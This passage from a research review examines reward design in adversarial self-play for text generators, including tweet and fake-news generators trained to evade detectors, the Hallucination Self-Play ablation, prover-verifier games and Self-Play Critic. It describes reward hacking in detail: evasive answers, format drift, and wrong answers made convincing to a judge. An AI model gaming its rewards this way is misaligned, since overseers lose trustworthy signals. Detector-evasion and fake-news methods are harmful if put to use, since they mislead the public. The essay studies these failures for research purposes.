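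Scialom and colleagues attribute much of the earlier instability to discriminators that are accurate only on the kind of text they were trained on. One discriminator, trained on ordinary samples from a summary generator, gave human summaries an average probability of 0.79 of being human. It gave 0.76 to summaries that the same generator wrote by always choosing the most probable next word, so it could hardly tell the two apart, even though these generated summaries most needed an accurate reward. A generator can therefore fail because its rewards are wrong, not only because they are rare.

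The collapse in Wong's case may also have a simpler cause, which is that the objective had no KL penalty. Wong didn't run the experiment with one, so the cause is still unknown.

### Eleven rules for tweets

Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2023), in *How well can machine-generated texts be identified*, trained small language models to write tweets that a detector would classify as human-written. The detector was a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classifying text, and its score was the main part of the reward. The generator usually received the first words of a real tweet and had to complete it.

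They also added eleven rules to the reward, which they drew up after examining preliminary runs and the logged prompts and responses. The rules show what kinds of output had been going wrong:

- symbols and filler: too many special characters, emojis, placeholder characters or markers for the start and end of a text, and too few words found in a dictionary
- repetition of the same word
- copying, where the output repeated much of the prompt
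- identical openings, where too many tweets in a batch began with the same word, or with a number
- ungrammatical text, as judged by a separate classifier.

The nonsense could be fairly fluent. Schneider and colleagues give this tweet as an example of what training produced without the rules: "Something for Administrator930 Macy's Displays! RIP Family Members". They say the grammar rule would have prevented it from earning a positive reward.

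If a tweet broke any rule, its worst penalty replaced the detector's score. This reward gate checked only the tweet's form.

The generators learned to evade the detector. During training, the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of machine-written tweets it catches with the share of its flags that are correct, fell from 0.93 or higher to 0.15 or lower for all four tweet generators. A fifth generator, trained on news articles with only the rule against identical openings, lowered F1 from 0.96 to 0.17. Schneider and colleagues take this as proof that the method could be adapted to produce fake news.

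None of these figures measures retained content. The tweet generators had no seed fact, and the paper does not measure whether a completed tweet stayed on the subject of its opening words. The omission matters more for the news generator, because the F1 could be 0.17 even if none of the articles made a false claim.

### Why a list of penalties is never complete

Each of the eleven rules blocks a failure that somebody had already seen. One rule covers tweets that begin with a number. Schneider and colleagues explain that if one such tweet gets past the detector, the generator may learn that similar openings work too. They could write a rule for this because the pattern was easy to spot in a batch of tweets. As training continues, the generator becomes more likely to write any kind of text that fools the detector and that the rules still allow.

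A missing fact is much harder to spot. Suppose the bridge generator writes, "The Harbour Bridge will close for repairs, the council said on Friday." The sentence is grammatical, contains no odd symbols, repeats nothing and doesn't copy its instruction, so it would pass the rules on form. A thousand similar sentences would also pass if their openings varied. The only problem is that the sentence leaves out "six weeks", which a reader can't know without checking the instruction. Someone who skims a log for strange-looking text will probably never write a rule for this failure.

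Li and colleagues argued in 2017 that hand-written rewards cannot cover everything that matters in a conversation, which is why they used a learned discriminator. Even so, they added a hand-written penalty for words that the generator had already used, and they report that it dramatically reduced repetitive replies. Such penalties do seem to reduce the specific failures they target, but it is hard to say by how much, since neither paper counts the failures with and without them.

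Schneider and colleagues found that setting a rule's threshold too strictly could make training fail, as happens when almost no output passes a gate. They relaxed the grammar rule for their largest tweet generator. Its tweets then evaded the detector best of all, with a detector F1 of 0.004, but the language was worse.

### A reward for being mistaken for another model

These generators were small by current standards, and most wrote poorly to begin with. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used a capable pretrained model and a much stronger judge. It trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to give answers that DeepSeek V4 Flash would attribute to itself. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to having written the answer. The judge was fixed, and the training included a KL penalty.

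The tasks were commonsense questions, school mathematics, programming and database queries. A program can check the answers to all of them, but the reward did not use the correct answers. Accuracy on new questions still rose in every task, by 5 to 13 percentage points, averaged over three runs. The judge saw both the question and the answer, and it was more likely to claim a correct answer than a wrong one. Changing a correct answer into a wrong one lowered its reward by more than adding an irrelevant heading changed it.

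Here a correct answer, which the designers wanted, usually raised the reward, whereas in the fake-news case the required content lowers it. So training against a model's verdict does not always destroy content, and much depends on what the judge rewards.

Still, some runs went wrong. The table lists them separately because they used different rewards, and shows accuracy on new questions before and after training.

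| Reward | Task and runs | What changed | Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's probability of having written the answer | Database queries, all three runs | Wrong answers became more convincing to the judge | Rose | 47.9% to 59.8% on average |
| GPT-5 Mini's verdicts on whether it could have written the answer | Mathematics, the only run | Final answers appeared in mathematical typesetting code | Rose | 55.7% to 33.1% |
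| DeepSeek's probability that the answer was correct | Database queries, one of three runs | Prose appeared around the query | Did not rise | 47.9% to 0% |
| Correct or incorrect according to the answer key | Commonsense questions, two of three runs | Explanations disappeared | Not reported | 57.9% to 67.9% and 68.9% |

In the database runs with the indistinguishability reward, the generator saw each training question twice. Between the first time and the second, the average probability the judge gave to DeepSeek having written the incorrect answers rose from 0.36–0.40 to 0.47–0.49. For correct answers it stayed near 0.95. The rise could be reward hacking, with the generator learning to make wrong queries look like DeepSeek's, or the wrong queries could have become less wrong. The study found some support for the second explanation in programming, where the program that passed more tests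 had the higher reward in 62% of comparisons between two failed programs. It reports no such comparison for database queries.

The collapse to 0% happened with a different reward. In that run, DeepSeek judged whether the answer was correct, not whether DeepSeek had written it. The checking program accepted a database query only on its own or in a single block marked as code, but the generator began to put explanatory prose around the block. This format appeared in none of the first 400 training outputs and in 391 of the last 400. The judge rated most of these 391 answers as more likely correct than not. But the average reward didn't rise as the format spread, so the generator doesn't seem to have added the prose because it increased the reward. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* concludes only that the judge failed to penalise it. The 0% score is weak evidence about the queries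 themselves, many of which may have been correct.

A similar drift occurred with an indistinguishability reward when GPT-5 Mini replaced DeepSeek as the judge. In mathematics, the share of verdicts that accepted the generator's answers as GPT-5 Mini's own rose from 85% to 88%, while measured accuracy fell by more than 22 points. This looks like reward hacking, but the checking program rejected the typesetting code, so some of the measured drop may come from correct answers in the wrong format. The result also comes from a single run, and the same judge led to higher accuracy in the other three tasks.

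The runs with the answer key are perhaps the most instructive for a designer who plans to make a reward conditional on one required item. The prompt asked for an explanation followed by a letter, but the reward depended only on whether the letter was right. In one run, the average answer shrank from 82 tokens (words or parts of words) to at most five within 15 training steps, leaving just the letter and its label. The reward was perfectly accurate and the generator's accuracy improved by ten points, but the generator dropped the explanation, which the reward didn't cover.

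That run also reverses the order of events in the sparse-reward explanation, because the collapse came first and removed the training signal. Once the answers had shrunk, the four answers to a question almost always agreed, and 87% to 98% of groups had four equal rewards.

The study suggests adding a light format check to the reward. That would probably stop both kinds of format drift, but it is another rule written after someone noticed the failure.

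### Rates and causes

A single logged output is enough to prove that a failure happens, but measuring how often it happens requires a random sample of outputs and a way to check each one. The count of 391 in 400 was possible because a program could recognise the format. The researchers picked out Wong's examples and the tweet about Macy's, so these don't show whether such failures occur in half of all outputs or only a handful.

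Reading a few random outputs can also miss a failure that matters later. In the bridge example, someone who read 100 random articles before training would have had a 61% chance of seeing none of the 0.5% that the faulty gate always passed, even though training favours those articles. *Debate as Reward* reports reading the highest-scoring outputs instead, which is a better way to find such exploits but gives no estimate of how common they are.

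The causes of low rewards are hard to identify from a training log. Schneider and colleagues print seven lines from one of their logs. Three tweets written without an opening from a real tweet earned rewards of 0.96 or more. Three of the four that continued a real tweet earned slightly less than zero, including one about a cancelled Ozzy Osbourne concert. The detector may have scored specific news lower than vague chat. Human openings may also be harder to continue convincingly, or the tweets may have broken one of the eleven rules, which the log wouldn't show because it gives only the final reward. Seven lines are too few to separate these explanations, and even thousands might not be enough if the opening, the subject and the rules all varied together. To separate them, researchers have to change one part of the reward, leave the rest alone and train the generator again.

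## An experiment that removed the safeguards

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the generator's reward in Hallucination Self-Play, retrained the generator without them, and checked how many of its answers were still hallucinated.

The generator receives a question and documents that contain the answer, and has to write a plausible but hallucinated answer. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset that gives a short correct answer to each question. The detector reads the documents and the generated answer and lists any passages it classifies as hallucinated. If the list is empty, the detector has classified the whole answer as faithful.

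### Rewarding errors that are hard to detect

The detector's output varies from run to run, so Yang and colleagues run it ten times on each generated answer and calculate the flag rate, the share of runs in which it flags the answer as hallucinated. The detector reward is

> 1 − flag rate, if at least one run flags the answer
>
> 0, if no run does

An answer that three of the ten runs flag gets a reward of 0.7, and one that all ten flag gets 0. The highest possible reward is 0.9, for an answer that only one run flags.

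Yang and colleagues give no reward for an answer that fools the detector every time. They want hallucinations that are difficult but still possible to detect, because they also train the detector with GRPO, and it would learn nothing from an example that it always got wrong. The rule also helps avoid rewarding answers that contain no hallucination, since an answer that the detector never flags may well be accurate.

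That protection is limited, however. If each run has a probability p of flagging an answer, the answer's average reward is

> (1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁰

The second term removes the reward that never-flagged answers would otherwise earn. An accurate answer with a 1% chance of being flagged on each run earns only 0.09 on average. But one with a 10% chance earns 0.55, slightly more than the 0.50 earned by a real hallucination that the detector catches half the time. A generator could still score well with accurate answers that the detector occasionally flags by mistake.

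### Two ways to pass the gate

The reward gate is meant to block accurate answers. A generated answer must pass at least one of two tests to earn the detector reward.

The missing-answer test passes a response if it doesn't contain the correct answer from HotpotQA. A simple text search would miss abbreviations and alternative names, so Yang and colleagues also ask a language model whether the response mentions the answer in another form.

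The new-name test uses software that recognises named entities, such as people, places, organisations and dates. A response passes if it contains an entity that appears in neither the question nor the documents. This test is for responses that give the correct answer but add an unsupported detail.

In the bridge example, suppose that the council's notice of the six-week closure names no engineer and gives no cause. If the question is how long the closure will last, the rules treat these answers as follows:

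| Answer | Hallucinated? | Test passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six weeks" | No | Neither | 0 |
| "Six months" | Yes | Missing answer | Detector reward |
| "Six weeks, according to the engineer Maria Holt" | Yes | New name | Detector reward |
| "Six weeks, because inspectors found cracks in a cable" | Yes | Neither | 0 |
| "The council has published details of the closure" | No | Missing answer | −1, because it is evasive |

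The answer about the cracks is a real hallucination, but it gets no reward because it contains the correct answer and no new name. The gate therefore steers the generator towards wrong answers and invented names, and away from invented causes. A detector trained on the generator's output would be trained on fewer examples of the kinds of hallucination the gate rejects.

The gate can also make the opposite mistake and let an accurate answer through. The language model might recognise "42 days" as another way of writing "six weeks", but the software may treat it as a new entity because those words aren't in the notice. One mistaken test is enough for the answer to pass. As the formal case for gates showed, an error that favours the same kind of answer every time is much more dangerous than a random one.

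The model that checks for alternative names is the base model from which both the generator and the detector started. Yang and colleagues chose it to avoid any outside supervision, but it may share blind spots with the generator whose output it checks.

### How the missing-answer test created a second hack

With the gate in place, the generator began to give trivial or evasive answers or to refuse to answer. Yang and colleagues call this an unexpected form of reward hacking.

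An example from the paper shows how an evasive answer differs from a hallucination. The question is when an English chemist died, and it identifies him only as the person who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. One response names William Crookes and describes him as a prominent chemist active in the mid-19th century. This is evasive because it doesn't give the year he died. Another response gives the year as 1905. This is a hallucination because it answers the question but gets the year wrong.

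Crookes died in 1919. Neither response contains that year, so both pass the missing-answer test, which can't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. The detector doesn't help, because it checks whether the documents support what the response states. They may well support everything in the evasive response, in which case the detector should not flag it.

Before the gate was added, plain, accurate answers would already get past the detector, so the generator didn't need evasive ones. With the gate, accurate answers earned no reward, and evasive ones became the easiest alternative. Evasive answers also cause label errors, and a detector trained on enough of these errors could learn to flag vague but accurate statements.

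The remedy was another check, which gives a reward of −1 to refusals and evasive answers. A list of keywords identifies the refusals, and the base model identifies the evasive answers. Evasion therefore earns less than a hallucination that the detector always catches, which earns zero.

### What happened without the safeguards

Yang and colleagues ran the ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what they do, on a generator with four billion parameters. They tested each version on 500 questions kept out of training. They counted the answers with a positive reward, which they would keep for training the detector, and averaged their rewards. They also checked by hand whether ten randomly chosen answers from each version were hallucinated.

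| Version | Hallucinated, out of 10 checked | Positive reward, out of 500 | Average reward of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| No gate | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |
| No evasion penalty | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| Neither | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

None of the ten checked answers from the version with no gate was hallucinated, so most or all of its 500 answers would probably enter the detector's training data with the wrong label. Someone who looked only at the rewards would still choose this version, because it has the highest average reward and all its answers appear usable.

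The evasion penalty makes no difference without the gate, because a generator that gives accurate answers isn't being evasive. Testing the penalty only on the ungated system would have made it look useless.

Ten answers per version are enough to show the large difference between the full system and the ungated one. If the two had the same true rate of hallucination, a split as extreme as nine to zero would occur about once in 8,000 comparisons. But the individual percentages are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 55% to almost 100% for the full system's 90%, 35% to 93% for the 70% without the evasion penalty, and 0% to 31% for the 0% without the gate.

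The difference between nine and seven is therefore no evidence that the evasion penalty works. A gap of two or more would appear in over half of such comparisons even if the penalty had no effect on the hallucination rate. Yang and colleagues also report only one result for each version. In other experiments, repeated runs with the same reward can end very differently, so these intervals understate the uncertainty.

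The counts out of 500 are more precise, and they suggest that the penalty has a drawback, since it cut the number of usable answers from 277 to 91. If the hand-checked answers are representative of the usable ones, the full system would supply about 82 real hallucinations and 9 mislabelled answers, while the version without the penalty would supply about 194 and 83. The penalty would give cleaner data but less than half as many real hallucinations. It isn't obvious which set would train the better detector, and the ablation doesn't test this.

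The full system's answers were also not especially hard to detect. An average reward of 0.288 means the detector flagged the 91 usable answers in about 71% of runs. The other 409 answers earned zero or less. Some may have been hallucinations that the detector always caught, others hallucinations that it never caught, and the rest accurate or evasive answers. The published figures don't separate these groups, so it's unclear whether the generator mostly failed to write hallucinations or mostly failed to hide them.

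### An average reward that the formula cannot produce

The average of 1.000 is inconsistent with the published formula, which gives an answer at most 0.9 with ten detector runs. Averaging only the answers with a positive reward doesn't resolve the problem, because never-flagged answers earn zero and would be left out. The gate doesn't resolve it either, because it never multiplies the detector reward by more than 1.

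The paper's two versions differ in how they treat answers that fail both gate tests. The current version multiplies their detector reward by 0, and the earlier one multiplied it by −1. The earlier rule was meant as a penalty, but it had no effect on an accurate answer that the detector never flagged, because −1 times 0 is 0. This change can't explain the average of 1.000, which appears in both versions without comment.

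The most likely explanation is that the ungated runs used 1 minus the flag rate as the reward for every answer, without the exception for answers that the detector never flags. If the detector never flagged any of the 500 answers, each would get a reward of exactly 1, and all 500 would count as usable. This would also fit the high rewards that Yang and colleagues describe for faithful answers. The table could also contain an error, and the paper alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

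The answer affects how strongly the experiment supports the gate. If the exception was missing only from the ungated runs, those runs lacked two safeguards, and the collapse may not be due to the missing gate alone. If the exception was missing from every run, the comparison is fair, but the full system in the ablation isn't the one the formula describes.

With the exception in force, removing the gate might have produced a different failure. Accurate answers that the detector never flagged would have received no reward. The highest average reward, about 0.70, would have gone to answers with about a 23% chance of being flagged on each run, whether or not they were accurate. The gate would still have been needed to separate the accurate ones from the hallucinations, but the hallucination rate might not have fallen to zero.

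### Whether the detector improved

Yang and colleagues train the generator to help them build a better detector. After a round of training, they freeze the generator and collect its answers. They score these with the same gated reward, keep the ones with a positive score, and add an equal number of faithful answers from the base model. They don't use HotpotQA's own answers as the faithful examples because those are much shorter than a language model's usual answers.

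They tested the detector on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines several collections of claims and source documents. Its average score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. When they kept the generator frozen, the detector reached 83.3 after one round but fell to 73.6 after two.

This is fairly strong evidence against training repeatedly on the output of a generator that never changes. But the comparison isn't evidence about the gate, because it varies whether the generator keeps learning, not whether its answers have to pass the gate. A direct test would train one detector on the gated generator's output and another on the ungated generator's output.

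An earlier set of results may show the effect of label errors. After three rounds of training, the F1 of a detector that writes out its reasoning rose from 67.4 to 74.3 on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked the hallucinations. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 74.5. On question answering, the task closest to the generator's training, the detector's recall (the share of hallucinated answers it caught) rose from 63.8% to 76.3%, but its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) fell from 72.9% to 66.7%. Accurate answers labelled as hallucinations could have caused this fall, but so could any training that made the detector quicker to flag an answer.

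In this system, the gate determines what the generator learns to write and filters the examples that reach the detector. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of training data and the reward as separate parts of self-play with unequal roles. The ablation of Hallucination Self-Play removes both functions of the gate at once. A filter alone would have kept accurate answers out of the detector's training data, but if the ungated generator wrote only accurate answers, the filter would have left almost nothing to train on.

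### Checking planted errors in mathematics

Errors are easier to verify in mathematics, where a program can compare a solution with a known answer. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this kind of check in an earlier system for school mathematics problems, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model, the prover, to write correct solutions in a helpful role and incorrect ones in a sneaky role. In both roles, it had to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept.

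The reward depends on the verifier's score, v, and on whether the solution suits the role. For the sneaky role, q is 1 if the final answer is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Kirchner and colleagues require the reward r(v, q) to satisfy

> r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂
>
> r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

The first line requires even the least convincing wrong solution to receive a higher reward than the most convincing correct one. The second gives more convincing wrong solutions higher rewards. A sneaky prover can therefore never increase its reward by switching to a correct solution to convince the verifier.

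Hallucination Self-Play doesn't quite meet the first condition. A hallucination that the detector always catches and an accurate answer that fails the gate both earn zero, so the reward doesn't favor the hallucination until the generator can fool the detector. Adding 1 to the reward of every answer that passes the gate and isn't evasive would make the hallucination score higher, but any that pass by mistake would also get the extra point.

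The mathematics check shares one weakness with the missing-answer test. It counts a solution as correct only if its final answer matches the known one, so a solution with no answer counts as incorrect. But evasion should be less effective here because the verifier, unlike the hallucination detector, estimates whether the final answer is correct and is unlikely to give a high score to a solution without one.

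The sneaky solutions became subtler as training went on. People working under time pressure judged them less accurately, and GPT-4 rated more of their individual steps as correct. The helpful solutions were less often correct than those of a prover trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between two models to avoid this loss of correctness. A solver finds the solution, and a translator rewrites it in a form that the verifier can check. The translator's task explicitly includes staying faithful to the solver's solution.

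However, an answer key can't show which step of a solution is wrong. This matters in *SPC* (Self-Play Critic) by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), where a generator rewrites one correct step to contain an error and a second model, the critic, tries to detect it. *SPC* checks that the new step is wrong by having another language model complete the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counts as valid only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the correct answer and none from the altered step do.

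This test is strict, but it measures a step's effect rather than whether the step is true. If the model later corrects a real mistake, the test counts that error as invalid. A true but confusing step could count as an error if it made every completion go wrong.

In the normal version, Chen and colleagues penalise the generator for invalid errors and for valid errors that the critic detects. They also trained a version that left invalid errors out of its training data. The table shows the share of altered steps that were valid errors, and how often those errors fooled the original critic.

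| Generator | Valid errors | Valid errors that fooled the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 21.5% | 20.6% |
| Two rounds, invalid errors penalised | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| One round, invalid errors left out | 12.1% | 19.6% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all attempts that were both valid and undetected. This share rose from 4.4% to 10.2% with the penalty and fell to 2.4% without it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the generator with the penalty trained for two rounds and the other for one. But after one round each, the critic missed 32.5% of valid errors with the penalty and 19.6% without it.

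The version without the penalty was never rewarded for invalid errors, yet it produced more of them. This is probably because the errors that fool a critic tend to be small, and a generator that learns to make smaller changes will more often make one that doesn't matter. Filtering the training data kept the labels clean, but stopping the generator from drifting required penalizing invalid errors.

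Self-Play Critic also suggests why the frozen generator may have harmed the hallucination detector. After one round of training, the generator's valid errors fooled the updated critic only 13.2% of the time. When Chen and colleagues added examples from this pairing to the training data, the critic's score on a benchmark of mathematical reasoning fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the generator with the original, weaker critic, and training on those examples raised the score to 77.7%. They suspect overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples. A frozen generator would be prone to the same problem, because its hallucinations stay the same while the detector gets better at catching them.

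## Fake-news generators that check their own content

When researchers have a model turn a true news story into a false one, they usually have only the original to compare it with. Two kinds of drift can spoil the false story.

The article may become true, as when the bridge generator reports the real six weeks instead of six months, and its "fake" label is then wrong. Or it may drift from the original story, perhaps by turning into a report about a tunnel in another city. That article may still be false and therefore correctly labeled, but it no longer tests whether a detector can find an altered fact in a real event.

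A check for one kind of drift can miss the other completely. For example, an exact copy of the original article would pass a check that the text keeps to the story, even though the copy is entirely true and therefore not fake news.

Four research systems handle the problem differently. Mosallanezhad, Shu and Liu (*Topic-Preserving Synthetic News Generation*, 2020) trained a generator to continue a news item on a given topic. Chen, Huang and Dhingra (*Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, 2024) rewrote true stories as false ones to test detectors. Tian, Ho and Chen (*A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection*, 2025) made articles that were already fake harder to detect. Ma and colleagues rewrote true stories to train the detector in the fake-news RADAR.

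| System | Check that the article is false | Check that it keeps to the story | Evidence on the check's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosallanezhad and colleagues | None | Topic similarity in the reward | Varied its weight, but reported only fluency |
| Chen and colleagues | Ten votes on whether it contradicts the original | Limit on edits | Counted the contradiction check's failures, but ran no version without it |
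| Tian and colleagues | None | Similarity to the fake original | Had people check the meaning of a sample, but ran no version without the similarity score |
| Ma and colleagues | None, only an instruction | None, only an instruction | No check to test |

### Rewarding an article for staying on topic

Mosallanezhad and colleagues built their system on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They first fine-tuned it on news, then left it unchanged and trained a separate program to choose each next word from GPT-2's 50 most probable options. The topic is the opening words of an existing news item. After each word, the program earns

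> α × topic similarity + β × word overlap + λ × (1 − probability of being fake)

For topic similarity, GPT-2 converts the topic and the text so far into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Mosallanezhad and colleagues compare these lists instead of the words so that the program can't raise its score just by repeating the topic. The word overlap with existing news articles is meant to encourage a news style. The last term, the detector reward, comes from a fake-news classifier. Each of the three terms has a weight of 0.5.

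The reward is a plain weighted sum, like the one for Wong's spam rewriter, so a generator that strays from the topic can recover the lost reward by fooling the classifier.

The finished system had an average topic similarity of 0.342, compared with 0.313 for Grover (a language model designed to write news), 0.241 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0.176 for the original GPT-2. Mosallanezhad and colleagues measured this with the same cosine similarity that they used in the reward, so the result shows that training raised the score it was meant to raise. This is weaker evidence than an independent judgement of the articles. They also asked people to rate 75 articles, but on topic, the raters judged whether an article seemed to be about a single topic, not whether it was the topic the generator had been given.

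They tested each of the three weights at values from 0 to 1 while holding the other two at 0.5, so one setting had no topic term. But they reported only ROUGE-L for these settings, a measure of word overlap that they used to judge fluency. The topic weight had little effect on ROUGE-L, and its effect on topic similarity is unknown.

Topic similarity also doesn't prevent an article from becoming true. One sample from the fine-tuned GPT-2 begins with the wedding of Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, then dates it to 1814 and names the couple as Prince William and Kate Middleton. With the right year and couple, the sample would have been true and still on topic, and the reward has no term that would reliably separate the two versions. The generator also had no seed fact, so it had no particular claim to preserve.

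### Requiring a contradiction

Chen and colleagues began with 431 short NBC News items from March 2024, which were too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested. They used GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, as the generator, the content checker and the detector. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes eight versions of a story, with believable factual errors.
2. The content checker decides ten times whether each version conflicts with the original. A version needs more than eight "yes" votes to stay in.
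3. An edit limit removes versions unless they share more than 60% of their tokens with the original.
4. The detector rates how plausible the remaining versions are, and the most plausible one goes into the next round.

If no version passes, the generator writes eight more. The detector uses related news reports and produces an explanation of what looked suspicious, which is added to the generator's prompt before the next attempt. Chen and colleagues run six such rounds after a first, simple rewrite. They don't train the generator, so any improvement comes from this feedback and from choosing the best version.

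The contradiction check works like the reward gate in Hallucination Self-Play, in that a version's plausibility counts only if the version passes. The check always compares the new version with the true original, not the previous fake, so small changes can't add up unnoticed over several rounds.

Ten votes protect well against random mistakes. If the checker wrongly answers "yes" half the time for an accurate rewrite, that rewrite gets the nine or more "yes" votes it needs to pass only about 1% of the time. But if the wording misleads the checker 95% of the time, the rewrite passes 91% of the time. The risk is greater here because the checker is the same model as the generator.

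Chen and colleagues measured how often the check failed by reading all 431 final rewrites beside the originals. They found that 29, or about 7%, had passed the check even though they contained no error that contradicted the original. They removed these pairs, which left 402 true and 402 fake items.

They also compared 100 pairs from the first round with 100 from the last, and the failure rate was about 7% in both. This is encouraging, because repeated selection for plausibility could have favoured accurate rewrites that the checker misread. But seven failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate increase. Six rounds of choosing among a few candidates also apply much weaker optimisation pressure than thousands of reinforcement learning updates.

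Nobody knows how many of the 431 rewrites would have become true without the check, because no run left it out. GPT-4o might nearly always follow the instruction to add errors, in which case the check did little, or the check might have stopped many accurate versions.

Like the gate in Hallucination Self-Play, it can also reject usable fakes, because an invented detail may not contradict the original. The resulting test set probably contains fewer purely invented details than a real collection of fake news would.

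### Limiting the edits

The edit limit keeps a version close to the original wording, but a small edit can greatly change a story's meaning. One of the NBC items reported low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since the mass protests of 2022 over mandatory hijab laws. In the first round, the generator replaced Iran with Saudi Arabia. This changed only a few words, so it stayed within the limit, but the story now described an election in a country without an elected parliament. The detector identified the problem and rated the story's plausibility at 2.06 out of 10.

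By the third round, the story was set in Iran again, and the generator had changed the cause of the protests to fuel prices. That version scored 3.52. In the fifth round, the generator moved the election from Friday to Saturday and linked the protests to a building collapse. This version scored 9.17, even though the detector's explanation identified the day as wrong.

So the generator replaced its first error with a better one. The contradiction check allows this because it accepts any conflict with the original. That is enough for a test set, where the label only has to be "fake", but not for a generator with a fixed seed fact. If the task were to spread the claim about Saudi Arabia, the version with 9.17 would have lost that claim completely and still passed both checks.

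The edit limit doesn't stop an article from becoming true either, since an unchanged copy of the original has an overlap of 100%. It does restrict wholesale rewriting somewhat. The original items average 41 words, and the limit allows roughly 16 of them to be replaced. Ma and colleagues instead instruct their generator to keep the central event and a similar structure, but they don't measure whether it does.

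### Similarity to an article that is already fake

Tian and colleagues start with articles already labeled fake instead of turning true articles into false ones. The articles come from two existing datasets, one of Chinese social media posts and the other of English celebrity gossip. A language model rewrites each article, on the reasoning that it should remain fake if the rewrite keeps its meaning. Other language models then debate whether the new version is true, and a judge model decides.

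They define the generator's reward as

> 0.5 × evasion + 0.5 × similarity

Evasion is 1 if the judge classifies the article as true and 0 if it doesn't. A separate language model scores similarity from 0 to 1 by comparing the meaning of the new version with that of the fake original.

With these weights, an undetected article almost unrelated to the original receives a slightly higher reward than a perfect copy that the judge catches. This matters less because the published algorithm uses the reward only to determine when to stop. The generator improves because language models use the criticisms from the debate to improve the generator's written instructions, and that step doesn't use the similarity score. The main constraint keeping the generator close to the original meaning is an instruction to preserve it.

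On the gossip articles, the evasion rate rose from 0.551 after the first revision to 0.594 after the second, while similarity fell from 0.896 to 0.885. The total reward rose by 0.015, with evasion adding 0.021 and similarity subtracting 0.006. This increase was below the 0.05 threshold for continuing, so the process was close to stopping. The drop in similarity is small, and two revisions are weak evidence of a trend.

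A rewrite can be very similar to a fake article without keeping its falsehood. Most fake articles contain many true statements, and the label may depend on a single false one. Suppose a fake report about the bridge makes ten statements and only "six months" is false. A rewrite that corrects it to "six weeks" and keeps the other nine statements would be accurate but still labeled "fake", and it would probably get a high similarity score.

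A rewrite can also weaken a claim without removing it. Tian and colleagues quote a gossip item in which Kanye West had another outburst in Paris that pushed his wife, Kim Kardashian, over the edge. In the rewrite, his behaviour "reportedly caused tension between the couple". Both versions describe the same trip and quarrel, but the weaker claim is much more likely to be true. The researchers count such softening as an improvement, and it may well make the article more believable. It could also fool a detector because less of the article is false.

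Human evaluators found that 98% of the refined articles in a sample kept the original meaning. This is decent evidence that the refined articles rarely strayed from the original story, but weaker evidence that the false claims survived, because a person could reasonably judge that the Paris item had kept its meaning. Tian and colleagues don't report a separate check of the claims that made the articles fake.

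Tian and colleagues describe one case of drift. The original article was about the actress Kate Hudson's supposed break-up with her boyfriend, and the rewrite added an argument in an organic grocery store, a basket of imported avocados and a barefoot walk on the beach. They say these details made the article easier to recognise as fake. So content drift doesn't always help a generator fool the detector, and in cases like this the detector reward discourages it.

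### Training on the rewrites that succeed

Of the two systems that turn true stories into false ones, only the fake-news RADAR, by Ma and colleagues, changes the generator's weights. They wanted to avoid the instability of reinforcement learning, and they point out that a detector's score contains very little information about why an article failed or how to revise it. They therefore use written feedback and fine-tuning, and add examples of successful rewrites to the prompt.

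In each round, the generator rewrites a fixed set of real articles. A rewrite counts as a successful attack if the detector gives it a probability above 0.6 of being real. The training program ranks the successful rewrites by that probability and picks one of the top few at random. It then takes one training step that makes the generator more likely to write that text.

This replaces a numerical reward with a cut-off, but the selection can still favour accurate articles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of rewrites have lost their planted error, and that 90% of these score above 0.6, compared with 10% of the rewrites that are still false. Almost a third of the successful attacks would then be accurate articles. Ranking by score could raise that share further, since the detector should give its highest scores to articles that are true.

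The KL penalty does little to keep the generator from writing accurate, neutral news articles, because the original model would easily write them too. The weights probably don't move far in any case, because training takes only six steps, one in each of six rounds.

Written feedback may lead a generator back to the truth more quickly. In one example from Ma and colleagues, an article invites readers to pre-order a video game before its launch on 14 February 2025. The detector flags the date as suspicious, and the feedback recommends making the dates consistent and revising the flagged words to remove implausible details. If the date is the planted error, the easiest way to follow this advice is to remove the error. The generator's instructions still require at least one factual change, so it might plant a different error, as GPT-4o did in the Iran story, or it might fail to plant one.

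The published training procedure has no step that checks whether a rewrite still contains an error. The detector never compares a rewrite with its original. The language model that writes the feedback receives both texts, which is all the input a contradiction check would need, but it is asked only to explain why the detector caught the article and how to avoid that. It also runs only when an article's score is at or below a set threshold. The rewrites that do best against the detector are the most likely to be accurate, and they can enter the training data without any model comparing them with the originals.

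When Ma and colleagues removed either the feedback or the examples, the final detector's performance fell by less than two points. Removing both lowered it by 2.8 points. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback. Both groups tested the parts of their systems that make the attacks stronger, but neither measured how adding or removing a safeguard affects the content.

### More convincing, or less false?

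A detector can do worse on rewritten articles because their false claims are more convincing or because they contain fewer false claims. Chen and colleagues have the best evidence for distinguishing between these explanations.

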